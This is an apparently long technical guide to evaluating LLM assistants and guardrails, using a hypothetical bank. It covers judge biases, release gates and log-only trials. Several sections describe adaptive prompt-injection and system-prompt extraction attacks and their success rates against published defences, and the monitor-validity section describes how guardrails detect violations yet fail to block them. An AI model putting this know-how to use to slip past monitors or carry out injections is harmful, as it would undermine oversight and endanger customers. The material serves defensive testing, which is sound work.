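The order of the answers matters more when they are hard to judge. When the order changed, GPT-4o-mini reversed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of general conversations, and 38% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on JudgeBench.

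Question order can affect a judge even when it grades one reply at a time. In *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026), four small models answered checklists about whether a reply complied with rules on matters such as privacy. Reordering the questions reduced a judge's agreement with the correct labels by up to 25 percentage points.

Judges may also prefer longer answers, but the evidence conflicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, which included Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also tested these three models, using pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Llama scored +0.44 and Gemini +0.40 for preferring the longer answer, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, at −0.12.

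The second test isolates length better, because in ordinary pairs the longer answer may also be more complete. A good judge should often choose the longer answer for that reason, so a correlation near zero is surprising. The bank can test its own judge by padding some good replies with repetition and checking whether their scores rise.

A judge may also favour text from its own model or a related one. *Judging the Judges* found that judges choosing between Gemini's and Claude's answers did not consistently favour their own model family. Dussert cites stronger evidence from a study of job applications, which measured a bias of 67% to 82% toward a model's own family. Using a judge from a different developer is a simple precaution.

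### Checking a judge against people

To validate a judge, the bank needs replies that its own staff have graded. The share of verdicts on which the judge and the staff agree can be a misleading measure. If 90% of the replies are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with the staff 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, mentioned earlier, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

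κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

For the judge that approves everything, both values are 0.9 and kappa is zero.

Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason, can explain only part of the gap. With three balanced outcomes (first answer, second answer or tie), chance agreement is one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out and kappa appears to include. Their advice to report kappa is still sound.

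A judge's rank also depends on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but second to last on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend validating a judge on at least two kinds of test and running it at least three times, as well as swapping the order of the answers. Newer models have improved on JudgeBench's harder questions. Kappa rose from 0.31 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 0.61 for its GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88.

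A fairly good judge can still distort the results. *The RAT* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge of applications that search documents. The model recognised most successes but also approved many failures, so the measured success rates were too high.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If half of an assistant's answers are good, the judge accepts 60% of them all (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). If 90% are good, it accepts 84%. The judge therefore overstates the weaker assistant's score and understates the stronger one's, so a real improvement of 40 points appears as 24.

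The correction described earlier for attack success rates also works here, but it adds uncertainty, because the bank has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels. Let *p* be the reported score from *n* replies and θ the corrected score. Let *q*₁ be the share of good replies the judge accepts, estimated from *m*₁ labelled examples, and *q*₀ the share of bad replies it rejects, estimated from *m*₀. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

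[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Suppose the judge reports 84% on 1,000 replies, and the bank has labelled 100 good and 100 bad replies to estimate the judge's error rates. The corrected score is 90%. A margin of error that ignored the judge's errors would be about 2 points either way, but the formula gives about 10, mostly because of uncertainty about how often the judge accepts good replies. Labelling 150 good replies and 50 bad ones instead would shrink the margin to about 8 points for the same amount of work. Lee and colleagues give a method for choosing this split from a small pilot sample.

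This correction treats the human labels as correct. If two staff members disagree about whether a reply is good, the bank has to decide on a label before it can measure the judge's accuracy.

### How the tools compare

The table describes the usual use of each kind of tool.

| | Evaluation framework | Safety testing tool | Runtime guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Typical questions | Hostile messages and planted text | Live traffic, mostly harmless |
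| Main result | An average score | The attacks that succeed, and how often | A verdict on one message or action |
| Timing | A report after the run | A report after the run | Usually a verdict before the item goes ahead |
| Standard | Reference answers or quality criteria | The attacker's goal or a policy | A policy |
| Change over time | Questions stay the same so that versions can be compared | Attacks may adapt to the replies | Attackers learn from what it blocks |

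Every row has exceptions. General frameworks can send hostile inputs. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) used HELM to run 24 models on five safety benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Inspect includes behaviour evaluations, and its sandbox is designed for agents that may do something dangerous. The bank could use such a framework for both quality and safety tests if it supplied attacks on its own assistant.

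The contrast between averages and worst cases depends on how people read the results. An attack success rate is also an average, although a single success can matter more than the rate. Worst cases matter in quality tests too. An assistant that answers 95% of questions correctly might still fail every one about bereavement. About 40% of the harnesses in the study can break scores down by group or topic, which helps find such failures.

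Some quality scorers run on live traffic, though only four of the 57 harnesses support this. In Dussert's framework, judges score each live reply and the user can see the scores. The framework stops sending requests to a model with poor results, but it doesn't block the reply that caused the problem. The small judges agreed with the labels on only 51.5% to 69.1% of the checklist answers across 49 test cases, which would be too unreliable for automatic blocking.

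Quality evaluations and safety tests can also both use reference answers and policies. A quality judge may apply a written policy on tone, and a safety test may check for a definite correct result, such as an unchanged email address in the database.

Safety tests aren't always adaptive, since a team can rerun a fixed list of attacks. Conversely, the evaluation platform built by Deniz and colleagues includes a jailbreak test in which an attacking model rewrites its prompts based on the replies. Published quality tests can lose value over time, as published attack lists do, but honest customers, unlike attackers, don't search for questions that a test left out.

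### When a better score hides a leak

Suppose the bank lets its assistant search past support conversations as well as the policy library. These conversations contain clear explanations by experienced staff, and the share of correct answers on 1,000 typical questions rises from 80% to 88%. But they also contain other customers' details. In 500 attempts by one invented customer to get another's address, the number of leaks rises from 1 to 15.

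The bank combines the two results into one score, giving equal weight to correct answers and attempts without a leak:

Before: (80 + 99.8) / 2 = 89.9

After: (88 + 97) / 2 = 92.5

The score rises by 2.6 points even though leaks are 15 times as common. The increase in leaks is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true leak rate hadn't changed and the attempts were independent, each of the 16 leaks would be equally likely to fall in either run, and the new version would have 15 or more of them only about once in 3,900 repetitions.

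Changing the weights doesn't reliably solve the problem. Correct answers rose by 8 points and leak-free attempts fell by 2.8, so the combined score improves whenever correct answers have a weight above 2.8 / 10.8, or 26%. Leaks are rare even in the worse version, so they barely change the average. The quality test alone would also miss the leaks, because its questions don't ask for anyone else's data.

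Deniz and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Their overall score, the average of nine areas, rose by 3.8 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The privacy score fell from 91.1 to 69.4, but a rise in jailbreak resistance from 51.4 to 90.2 more than offset the drop. The researchers also ranked the top 15 models with six sets of weights for different uses, such as healthcare and coding. GPT-4o's best and worst rankings were 13 places apart.

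The bank can avoid this by setting a separate minimum for each risk. Dussert's framework uses a weighted total but excludes any model that falls below the minimum on a single criterion, however high its total. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) similarly recommends separate tests for factual accuracy, privacy leaks and misuse. If the bank allows leaks in at most 0.5% of these attempts, the old version passes and the new one fails. The developers could then remove customers' details from the old conversations and run both tests again to see whether the better answers remain once the leaks are gone.

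## Custom evaluation harnesses in production

Teams build custom harnesses because some tests depend on facts that only their own organization has. A test for leaks between a bank's customers, for example, depends on which old conversations the assistant can search and whose address a customer may see. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), which studies how startups and individual developers evaluate LLM products, cites earlier research in which practitioners called standard benchmarks "useless" for their own contexts.

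*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests assistants against a manual of very specific banking conduct rules. One rule bars the assistant from discussing an account with the customer's spouse but allows it to do so with a joint holder. Another bars it from starting a loan application until the customer has stated the correct annual percentage rate for that product. The second rule is stricter than the European directive it is based on, so even a benchmark built from the law would not test for it.

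General-purpose guardrails do badly on rules like these. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists content risks for investment firms and their technology suppliers, and tests four guard models on hostile queries that testers at Bloomberg had collected. With their default policies, the models caught between 7% and 22% of the violating queries. Nearly all of them missed "Should I buy SPY today?", a request for advice about a stock fund. Adding the paper's risk categories to the models' instructions raised ShieldGemma's recall from 10% to 35%, but it also flagged 32.8% of normal business queries.

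Those guard models are old by now, and newer ones accept a policy at run time. But *SafePyramid* (2026) reports that these configurable models are competitive only on its simplest level, and that their performance collapses when rules depend on one another. A bank that gives such a model its policy still needs test cases to find out which rules the model applies correctly.

The bank also has to decide how much each error matters. Wrongly blocking a question about index funds delays the customer by a minute, but wrongly blocking a report of a stolen card may give a thief time to use the card.

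### What to take ready-made and what to write

The bank can take its attack collections from tools such as garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, which are regularly updated, because known jailbreaks, encodings and translations work against many products. It only has to supply the attack goals, such as getting a refund above $200. It can also start with ready-made detectors, because training one requires thousands of labelled examples.

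Teams can also use ready-made software to run the tests. With OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, a team supplies a file of texts, each marked with the guardrails it should trigger. The tool calculates precision and recall, and it can replay a conversation turn by turn to test checks that depend on earlier messages. In benchmark mode it also measures delay, by default on 25 samples. That is too few to estimate the slowest 5% of responses, since only one or two samples would fall in that group.

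The bank has to supply its own policy cases, harmless traffic and checks of the final outcome. A policy case pairs a situation with the verdict the bank's staff would give. Harmless traffic should come from the bank's customers, since false positive rates vary so much with the kind of message.

*TACT-Bench* (2026) includes a case in which a guardrail misread a company's records. A marketplace's back office had approved a refund, and the customer's profile showed the approval. Under the company's policy, that entry meant the claim had been reviewed. The guardrail found the entry but required separate proof of the review and blocked the refund three times, after which the assistant passed the customer to a human agent. A test case for this error needs the company's policy, an invented customer profile and a check that the refund goes out.

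The benchmark's other guardrail, which compares each tool call with fixed rules, made the opposite mistake. It let the assistant send a password reset link to an address on file, although the customer had said earlier that they could no longer access that inbox. Every argument was valid, so only a test that includes the whole conversation could catch this error.

### Testing with guardrails on and off

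The bank uses its harness in a repeating cycle. It runs quality and safety tests before release, then lets the guardrail log its verdicts on live traffic without blocking anything. If the results are good, the bank turns blocking on. Staff review samples of the verdicts, and incidents become test cases for the next release.

Before release, the harness should run each test with the guardrails on and again with them off, as in NVIDIA's comparison of four setups. Suppose the bank changes its model, and the share of attacks that succeed without guardrails rises from 8% to 20%. If the guardrails block the additional attacks, a team that tests only with the guardrails on will see no change, even though the bank now depends much more on that one layer of protection.

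Verma and colleagues also compared task completion on the same tool scenarios without a guardrail and with three guardrail settings. Average completion stayed between 70.2% and 71.3%, so the drop in unsafe actions didn't come from stopping legitimate work.

The best guardrail setting in their study depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unsafe tool calls in 8.0% of runs without a guardrail. Checking its written reply before allowing the call cut this to 2.4%, while checking the call itself cut it only to 6.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, checking the reply cut unsafe runs from 9.6% to 8.8%, and checking the call cut them to 5.6%. The reply check suited Claude because Claude tended not to make calls it had refused in writing. *The Harness Is the Model* similarly finds that the code around a fixed model changes how well the model complies with banking rules, by different amounts for different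 models. The bank should therefore repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model or the surrounding code.

Developers can also test the guardrail by itself, for example with Red Hat's verdict-only service. This is a quick way to test a new rule, but it doesn't show whether the application acts on the verdict.

### A release decision

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release process with five limits, which a company used for a marketing assistant. For example, a version had to complete at least 80% of its tasks and pass at least 95% of its safety tests. A version that met every limit went ahead. If it narrowly missed one, the developers reviewed it, and if any measure fell below 70% of its target, the process rejected it. In 38 runs, the process rejected two versions because their answers cited too few sources, and both would have passed without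 the separate limit on citations.

The 70% rule is too lenient for safety. Since 70% of 95% is 66.5%, a version that failed 30% of its safety tests would go to review rather than be rejected outright. The bank should set its limits on failures instead.

A measured rate may also be too uncertain to compare with a limit. *AgentAssay* (2026) adds a third verdict for this case, "inconclusive", which sends the release to a person. Suppose the bank passes a measure only if the whole 95% confidence interval meets the limit, and fails it only if no part of the interval does. The table gives invented results for a new version of the assistant.

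| Measure | Limit | Guardrails off | Guardrails on | 95% interval, guardrails on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (1,000 tasks) | At least 85% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 86–90% | Pass |
| Leaks of another customer's data (2,000 attempts) | At most 0.5% | 1.55% | 0.15% | 0.03–0.44% | Pass |
| Attacks that obtain a refund (1,000 attacks) | At most 1% | 8.4% | 0.6% | 0.2–1.3% | Inconclusive |
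| Harmless requests blocked (10,000 messages) | At most 0.5% | 0% | 0.70% | 0.55–0.88% | Fail |
| Delay that 95% of replies stay within (1,000 tasks) | At most 6 s | 4.1 s | 5.2 s | 4.9–5.6 s | Pass |

The bank doesn't release this version, because it blocks too many honest customers. Staff read the 70 blocked messages and find that 42 came from customers who had pasted in a suspicious text to ask about it. The developers change the guardrail to send such messages to a slower second check instead of blocking them.

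The team then has to rerun all five tests, because the change could let more attacks through and the second check adds delay. The guardrail blocks 31 of 10,000 new harmless messages, or 0.31%, with an interval of 0.21% to 0.44%. The team also increases the number of attacks to 4,000 to settle the inconclusive result, and 22 succeed, or 0.55%, with an interval of 0.34% to 0.83%. If the other three measures still pass, the version can move to a trial with live traffic.

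Staff should investigate the three leaks even though the version passed that test, because one may have a simple cause that an attacker could exploit repeatedly. Like the 3/*n* limit, the intervals apply only to independent attempts from the same source.

### Tuning on the test set

The second round needed new harmless messages because the developers had used the first 10,000 to change the guardrail. Testing on the same messages again would have shown only that the guardrail could handle messages its developers had already studied.

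Even choosing between settings can bias a result. Suppose the bank tries 20 settings on the same 1,000 harmless messages, and every setting has an actual false positive rate of 1%. Each should flag about ten messages, but some will flag fewer by chance. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically flag about five, so the bank would report a rate of 0.5% for a guardrail whose actual rate is 1%. In practice, the bias would be smaller because the settings would make many of the same errors.

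A demonstration in OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) has this problem. The guide sensibly tells developers to "evaluate what you deploy" and tests the same guardrail configuration that the application uses. But its automatic tuner adjusts the threshold of the jailbreak check and then scores the result on the same 16 examples. Eight of them are jailbreaks, so recall can change only in steps of 12.5 points. The tuner targets 90% recall, so it lowers the threshold until the check catches all eight.

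The tuner also adjusts a check for off-topic messages. The sample entries in its test file are labeled only for jailbreaks, which probably explains why the off-topic check scores zero for both precision and recall. The program treats this as poor recall and lowers the threshold in each of five rounds, from 0.95 to 0.70. A bank that copied this setup could block many more honest customers because of the missing labels.

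In another test in the guide, every guardrail scores 100% on 21 examples. The jailbreak check catches all eight attacks and flags none of the 13 other messages. But a check that catches only 69% of attacks in general would still catch all eight about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 21% of other messages would flag none of the 13 about as often. The examples are enough to show how the software works, but the bank would need far more to choose a threshold.

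The usual remedy is to keep two sets of test cases. Developers can use one as often as they like, while a different team holds the other and runs it only when a release is ready. The bank should also keep variants of the same attack together in one set. If a jailbreak is in the developers' set and its translation is in the other team's set, the final test isn't independent.

### Trials that log without blocking

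Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's classifiers in a month-long shadow deployment, a log-only trial. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber uses a trial to find legitimate requests that its rules have missed. A language model first reads the agent's code and drafts a list of what customers may ask. The team then compares the list with real traffic and adds any legitimate requests the list left out.

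To estimate a false positive rate from a trial, staff have to label a sample of the flagged messages. Suppose the bank's guardrail flags 1,200 of 200,000 messages, or 0.6%. Staff label a random 300 of the flagged messages and find that 240, or 80%, are harmless. The guardrail would therefore have blocked about 960 harmless messages, or 0.48% of the traffic.

The number of missed attacks is harder to estimate. If one unflagged message in 5,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. Staff can find more missed attacks by concentrating on messages that scored just below the threshold, but they also need a random sample because some attacks get very low scores.

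A trial also doesn't measure how attackers would change their methods or how honest customers would rephrase their requests, because the new guardrail isn't blocking anything yet. If it will replace an old guardrail, the old one should keep blocking during the trial so that customers aren't left unprotected.

People who build a guardrail usually want to switch it on, so they should set the criteria for doing so before they see the results. Wu (2026) did this in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* for a small system that uses language models to write daily reports. Wu's detector looks for reports that turn an internal error into a plausible but false story. Once switched on, it lowers quality scores and alerts a person, but doesn't block the reports. Before switching it on, Wu required a trial with no recurring false alarm left unfixed, almost no cost on quiet days, and either one confirmed detection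 or no alarms.

On its first live run, the detector raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that appeared in about ten sources. The alarm would have recurred every day. After Wu fixed it, the detector ran for 26 days without raising another.

Wu then found that the switch didn't work, because the program that started the detector never loaded the file with the setting. The detector would have stayed in log-only mode indefinitely. Automated tests had also been adding invented failures to the live records for about two months. Even after these problems were fixed, the detector's verdicts did not affect the scores on the first day of enforcement, because the software added them after preparing the scoring instructions. The reports nevertheless stated that they had.

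The detector raised no alarms in the 12 recorded days of enforcement. Wu's rules, written in advance, required reporting its precision in this case as undefined instead of as 100%. This was one person's system, so it is weak evidence of how often such faults occur. Still, the bank could check for them by sending a known violation through the live system after turning blocking on and confirming that the guardrail stops it.

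### When a detector finds a match and nothing happens

*Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, October 2026) examines cases in which a guardrail is running but the evidence of a violation never leads to a decision. In one case, a NeMo Guardrails detector that searches for text patterns reported a match in the model's output. The framework still allowed the output because no code converted the detector's result into a decision to block. A later version added the missing connection and blocked the same text.

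With the same fault, the bank's guardrail would detect another customer's account number in a reply but send the reply anyway. A better detection pattern wouldn't help, and the detector would get a perfect score if tested alone.

Liao confirmed 18 such cases in 11 groups of related software projects. Fourteen affected points where the software enforces a rule, for example by blocking text, stopping a tool call or asking a person for approval. Three affected the information given to a verifier or a safety prompt, and one affected a monitoring record. Three of the 18 were in Promptfoo, so such a fault can also distort a safety test.

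The cases form four families, according to where the path from evidence to decision first broke.

| Family | Cases | What went wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 5 | The evidence was in a part of the data that the monitor didn't read | Put the test text only in that part |
| Adapter | 5 | The detector's result didn't lead to the intended action | Trigger a positive result and check the action |
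| Authority | 4 | Two fields described the same event, and the monitor relied on the wrong one | Make the two fields disagree |
| Surface | 4 | The monitor didn't cover a new kind of input or stream | Put the test text only in the new input or stream |

In Liao's canary test, the tester plants a harmless marker that the guardrail should catch, such as the name of a forbidden tool or an invented password. One check tests whether the monitor received the marker, and another tests whether the right action followed. In the NeMo case, the first check passed and the second failed. If the monitor had never received the text, the first check would have failed too, and the developers would have known to look for the fault earlier in the path.

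The position of the marker matters more than its wording. If the bank puts an invented account number in both the chat message and a tool argument, the guardrail may catch the one in the message, and the test would pass even if the guardrail never checks tool arguments. The bank therefore needs a separate test for each place. It should also send a similar but permitted text, because an application that has crashed or blocks everything would otherwise seem to pass.

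Ordinary tests can miss these faults because the application keeps working. Liao compared different kinds of test on five representative cases, and all five passed the normal functional checks. Checking only whether the monitor had received the evidence was insufficient for two of them.

Liao looked for public repairs that could be reproduced reliably, so the number of cases doesn't estimate how common these failures are. Liao confirmed none in a random batch of 55 merged code changes. A later search of 300 recent proposed code changes confirmed one more case and left three under investigation. The study compares a faulty version with a repaired one, so it doesn't show that any of these protections had worked before and then broke. In eight cases, the software had added a new kind of input or data that existing rules didn't yet cover.

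For each rule, Wu's test software switches the rule off and reruns an old incident that the rule should catch. If the detector still flags the incident, the test isn't measuring that rule. Wu's system had once run for months with 67 checks that contained no instructions, and all of them had passed.

### After the guardrail goes live

The bank can limit the damage from a bad release by turning blocking on for a small share of customers first. Zhou recommends deciding in advance what conditions would stop the rollout. For instance, the bank might switch back to the old version if the guardrail blocks more than 1% of a day's messages or if anyone confirms a leak.

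People still do much of the checking after release. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74% of survey respondents relied on people to check their agents' work, and 52% used LLM judges. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also had people review the results. Some teams sent experts the cases where the judge had low confidence, along with a random sample of the high-confidence cases. The random sample is important because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

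When staff find a failure, they should add the original message and related cases to the tests. After a fraud through the dispute form, for example, the bank could add versions of the same instruction that are reworded or placed in other fields. It should also add a legitimate request to change an email address, so that developers can't pass the tests by blocking every change.

A growing test set makes scores harder to compare over time. Maiorano's test set grew from 59 scenarios to 133, and the success rate fell as the set became more demanding. The bank can keep a fixed set for comparing versions and a growing set for finding new problems. Zhou recommends rerunning a fixed set after any change to the model, the prompts, the document search or a major part of the document library. Liao's cases are a reason to rerun it after changes to the guardrail software too.

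A policy change can also make old test cases wrong. One rule in *The Harness Is the Model* lets customers withdraw from consumer credit within 14 days. It draws on a European directive whose new version has applied since November 20, 2026. A bank with such a rule has to review the expected answers before rerunning the tests. Pal and colleagues log the policy version with each verdict, so a team can tell which rules were in force when the guardrail blocked a message.

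The guardrail can get worse even if the bank changes nothing. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that a classifier's built-in policy stays as it was at training, while customers and attackers change what they write. The bank also needs to label new samples of live traffic regularly, because a fixed test set won't reveal this change.

Those samples contain private information. A message about a missed payment may mention an illness or a divorce, and sending it to another company's LLM judge exposes it to more people. Pal and colleagues keep as little content as possible, restrict access to it and delete it on a schedule. Zhou also recommends testing the logs. The bank can send invented names and account numbers through the assistant, then search the logs to check that the software masked them.

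Deleting old conversations would also delete useful test cases, so staff should rewrite the important ones with invented details before the deletion deadline. They have to run each rewritten case to check that it still causes the failure. If a detector missed a customer called Will because it treated the name as a verb, a test that used "Dana" instead would no longer reveal the fault, which would still be in the product.

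## Determined attackers and protections outside the detector

A bank's test set contains attacks that somebody has already tried, but a fraudster whose message gets blocked can change it and try again. Researchers call this person an adaptive attacker. A defence that stops nearly every attack on a fixed list may stop few of an adaptive attacker's attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

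### Why known attacks are a poor guide

A detector judges a text only by certain features, such as its wording and structure, and blocks the text if they resemble those of known attacks. But the attacker writes the text, and many different texts can lead an agent to the same harmful action. The attacker needs only one whose features the detector doesn't block. The bank could block a wider range of features, but it would then block more honest customers.

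He, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* and compare several defences on AgentDojo, the simulated environment for testing agents. With one small open model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. With a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

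He and colleagues built their own defence, which, like AlignmentCheck, judges the agent's next action against the user's request. That request stays the same however the attacker rewrites the planted text. They trained a model to reason this way, and none of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time. Both defences are weak when the user is the attacker.

### DataFilter

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, report fixed and adaptive tests of their own defence. DataFilter is a language model with eight billion parameters that reads the user's request and the untrusted text, then copies the text, leaving out any planted instructions. The request helps it keep harmless instructions, such as items on a to-do list that the user wants summarised.

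With DataFilter, the worst of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for an unprotected agent, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. The researchers also wrote attacks aimed at DataFilter itself. None succeeded on AgentDojo, but this was a weak test because those attacks worked only 15.7% of the time even on an unprotected agent.

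A much stronger adaptive attack, which assumed knowledge of each defence, gave these results on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attack success rate | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74.2% |
| Marking untrusted text with delimiters | 99% | 75.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 95% | 73.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 94% | 72.2% |
| PromptArmor | 93% | 66.0% |
| DataFilter | 83% | 76.3% |

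DataFilter was the best of the five defences, but it still failed in more than four cases out of five. PromptArmor had allowed no successful attacks in its developers' own tests. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild PromptArmor because its code wasn't public, so their version may differ from the original. They consider the attacker's assumed knowledge unrealistic but useful as a worst case.

This contrast is a reason for caution about newer defences whose developers wrote the adaptive tests. For example, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that its tests found no reliable way to manipulate its input checker, and that detection improved when a language model replaced words in the attacks with synonyms. Those results may hold up, but DataFilter had also passed its developers' own tests.

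### An independent comparison

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences on 13 datasets of tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. Its adaptive attack used feedback from each defence. The table gives averages over the datasets, and its third column shows results for whichever of two fixed attacks worked better on average.

| Defence | Task score without attacks | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success |
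|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 11% | 86% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 79% |
| Prompt Guard | 66% | 30% | 92% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 37% | 58% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 21% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 26% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 1% |

Attention Tracker stopped almost every attack, but it rejected so much harmless text that the application was nearly useless. SecAlign++, a model trained to resist injections, looks like the best compromise, though it lowered the task score by 16 points. DataFilter lowered the score too, and by far more in this test than in its developers' tests. The unprotected application used a small model with four billion parameters, so the attack success rates may not apply to a stronger model.

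Geng and colleagues also planted false information that contained no instructions, to make the application give a wrong answer. This worked 81% of the time, both with no defence and with PIGuard. At the bank, a false fee in a retrieved document would look like any other fee. A detector could catch the error only by checking the fee against a source that the attacker can't edit.

### Nine ways to protect a secret

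In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. They put three invented secrets, including a login token, in an assistant's system prompt. A second language model tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round and using the replies to plan the next round. The assistant and the attacker both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

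Each secret in a reply added 0.30 to a leak score, while the assistant's name and long phrases from the system prompt added smaller amounts. The researchers ran each defence for up to 500 rounds, stopping early if the score reached 0.9, which normally meant that all three secrets had leaked.

| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Input screening with fixed patterns and an LLM classifier | 39 |
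| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Never |
| All of these together | Never |

An unprotected assistant had already revealed everything. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed when used alone. So did input screening, which runs outside the model, because the attacker kept finding wordings it didn't detect. Short tests were misleading. The worst score for the prompt with rules at both ends was only 0.05 after 25 rounds, but it reached 0.95 by round 277.

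The output filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. The researchers tested it in three runs of 500 rounds each, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The combined configuration also leaked nothing in three separate runs.

With the output filter removed from the combined configuration, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, but the worst score was 0.10, too low for the leak to include even one complete secret. Several defences together therefore protected the secrets in that run, although each had failed alone.

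### How far the output filter's result carries

The filter's perfect record is weak evidence that it prevents leaks, because the filter and the leak score check for nearly the same thing. The filter blocks replies that contain text from the system prompt, and the score counts replies that contain such text, so almost any reply that would have counted as a leak was bound to be blocked. The test shows that the filter's code worked, but it can't show that no information escaped. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the score would miss a secret that the model paraphrased or encoded.

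The filter also had the exact text to look for. This is practical for a login token, although the bank would do better to keep the token out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues recommend. It is less practical for customer records. The bank's code could compare each reply with the records the assistant has opened and block any address that belongs to someone other than the verified customer, but it would miss a reply that describes the location without giving the address, such as one that says the other customer lives opposite the cathedral.

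The filter offers almost no protection against harmful actions. If the assistant sends a $900 refund and replies "All done", the reply contains no secret for the filter to block. The evaluation didn't cover actions, injections planted in documents, or attacks that build up over several messages. Deep and several colleagues work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

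A fixed check works well when ordinary code can specify exactly what must never happen. For example, the refund system can enforce the bank's refund limit without reading the conversation. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly observes that defences tend to survive adaptive attacks when they depend on something the attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from.

### Minimal permissions

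An assistant can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, so restricting its tools limits the harm even when nobody recognises the attack. This is the remedy for what OWASP calls excessive agency. The bank could replace a general payment function with one that only returns a card fee to the account that paid it. A fraudster who completely controlled the assistant could then get an undeserved fee refund, but couldn't send money to another account.

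The narrow refund function makes the assistant less flexible. It can't compensate a customer whose old account has closed, so that customer has to wait for a member of staff. Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which agents become both more useful and easier to attack as they gain access to more data, tools and actions.

Wang and colleagues tested one version, in which the agent chooses the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text. The success rate of the worst fixed attack fell from 42.5% to 6.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 81.4% to 68.0%. In the *PromptArmor* comparison described earlier, a similar limit reduced the agent's useful work far more. The size of the loss evidently depends a great deal on how well the permissions fit the work.

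Permissions also can't distinguish a good use of a tool from a bad one. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that in 14 cases, 78% of one group, the attack used the same type of action as the user's legitimate task. For example, a bank's assistant that issues refunds needs permission to do so, and a fraudster would try to exploit the same permission. The bank therefore also needs rules about the account, the amount and the number of refunds.

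### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed a stronger separation in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). Their system, CaMeL, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides which tools to use. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL's parts.

A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A "quarantined" model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies policies that allow or deny the call based on those labels.

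In the dispute-form fraud, a staff member asks for a summary of the open disputes. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch the disputes, have the quarantined model summarise them, and display the result. The fraudster's comment can distort the summary, but it can't add a step that changes an email address, because the plan already exists and the quarantined model can't call tools.

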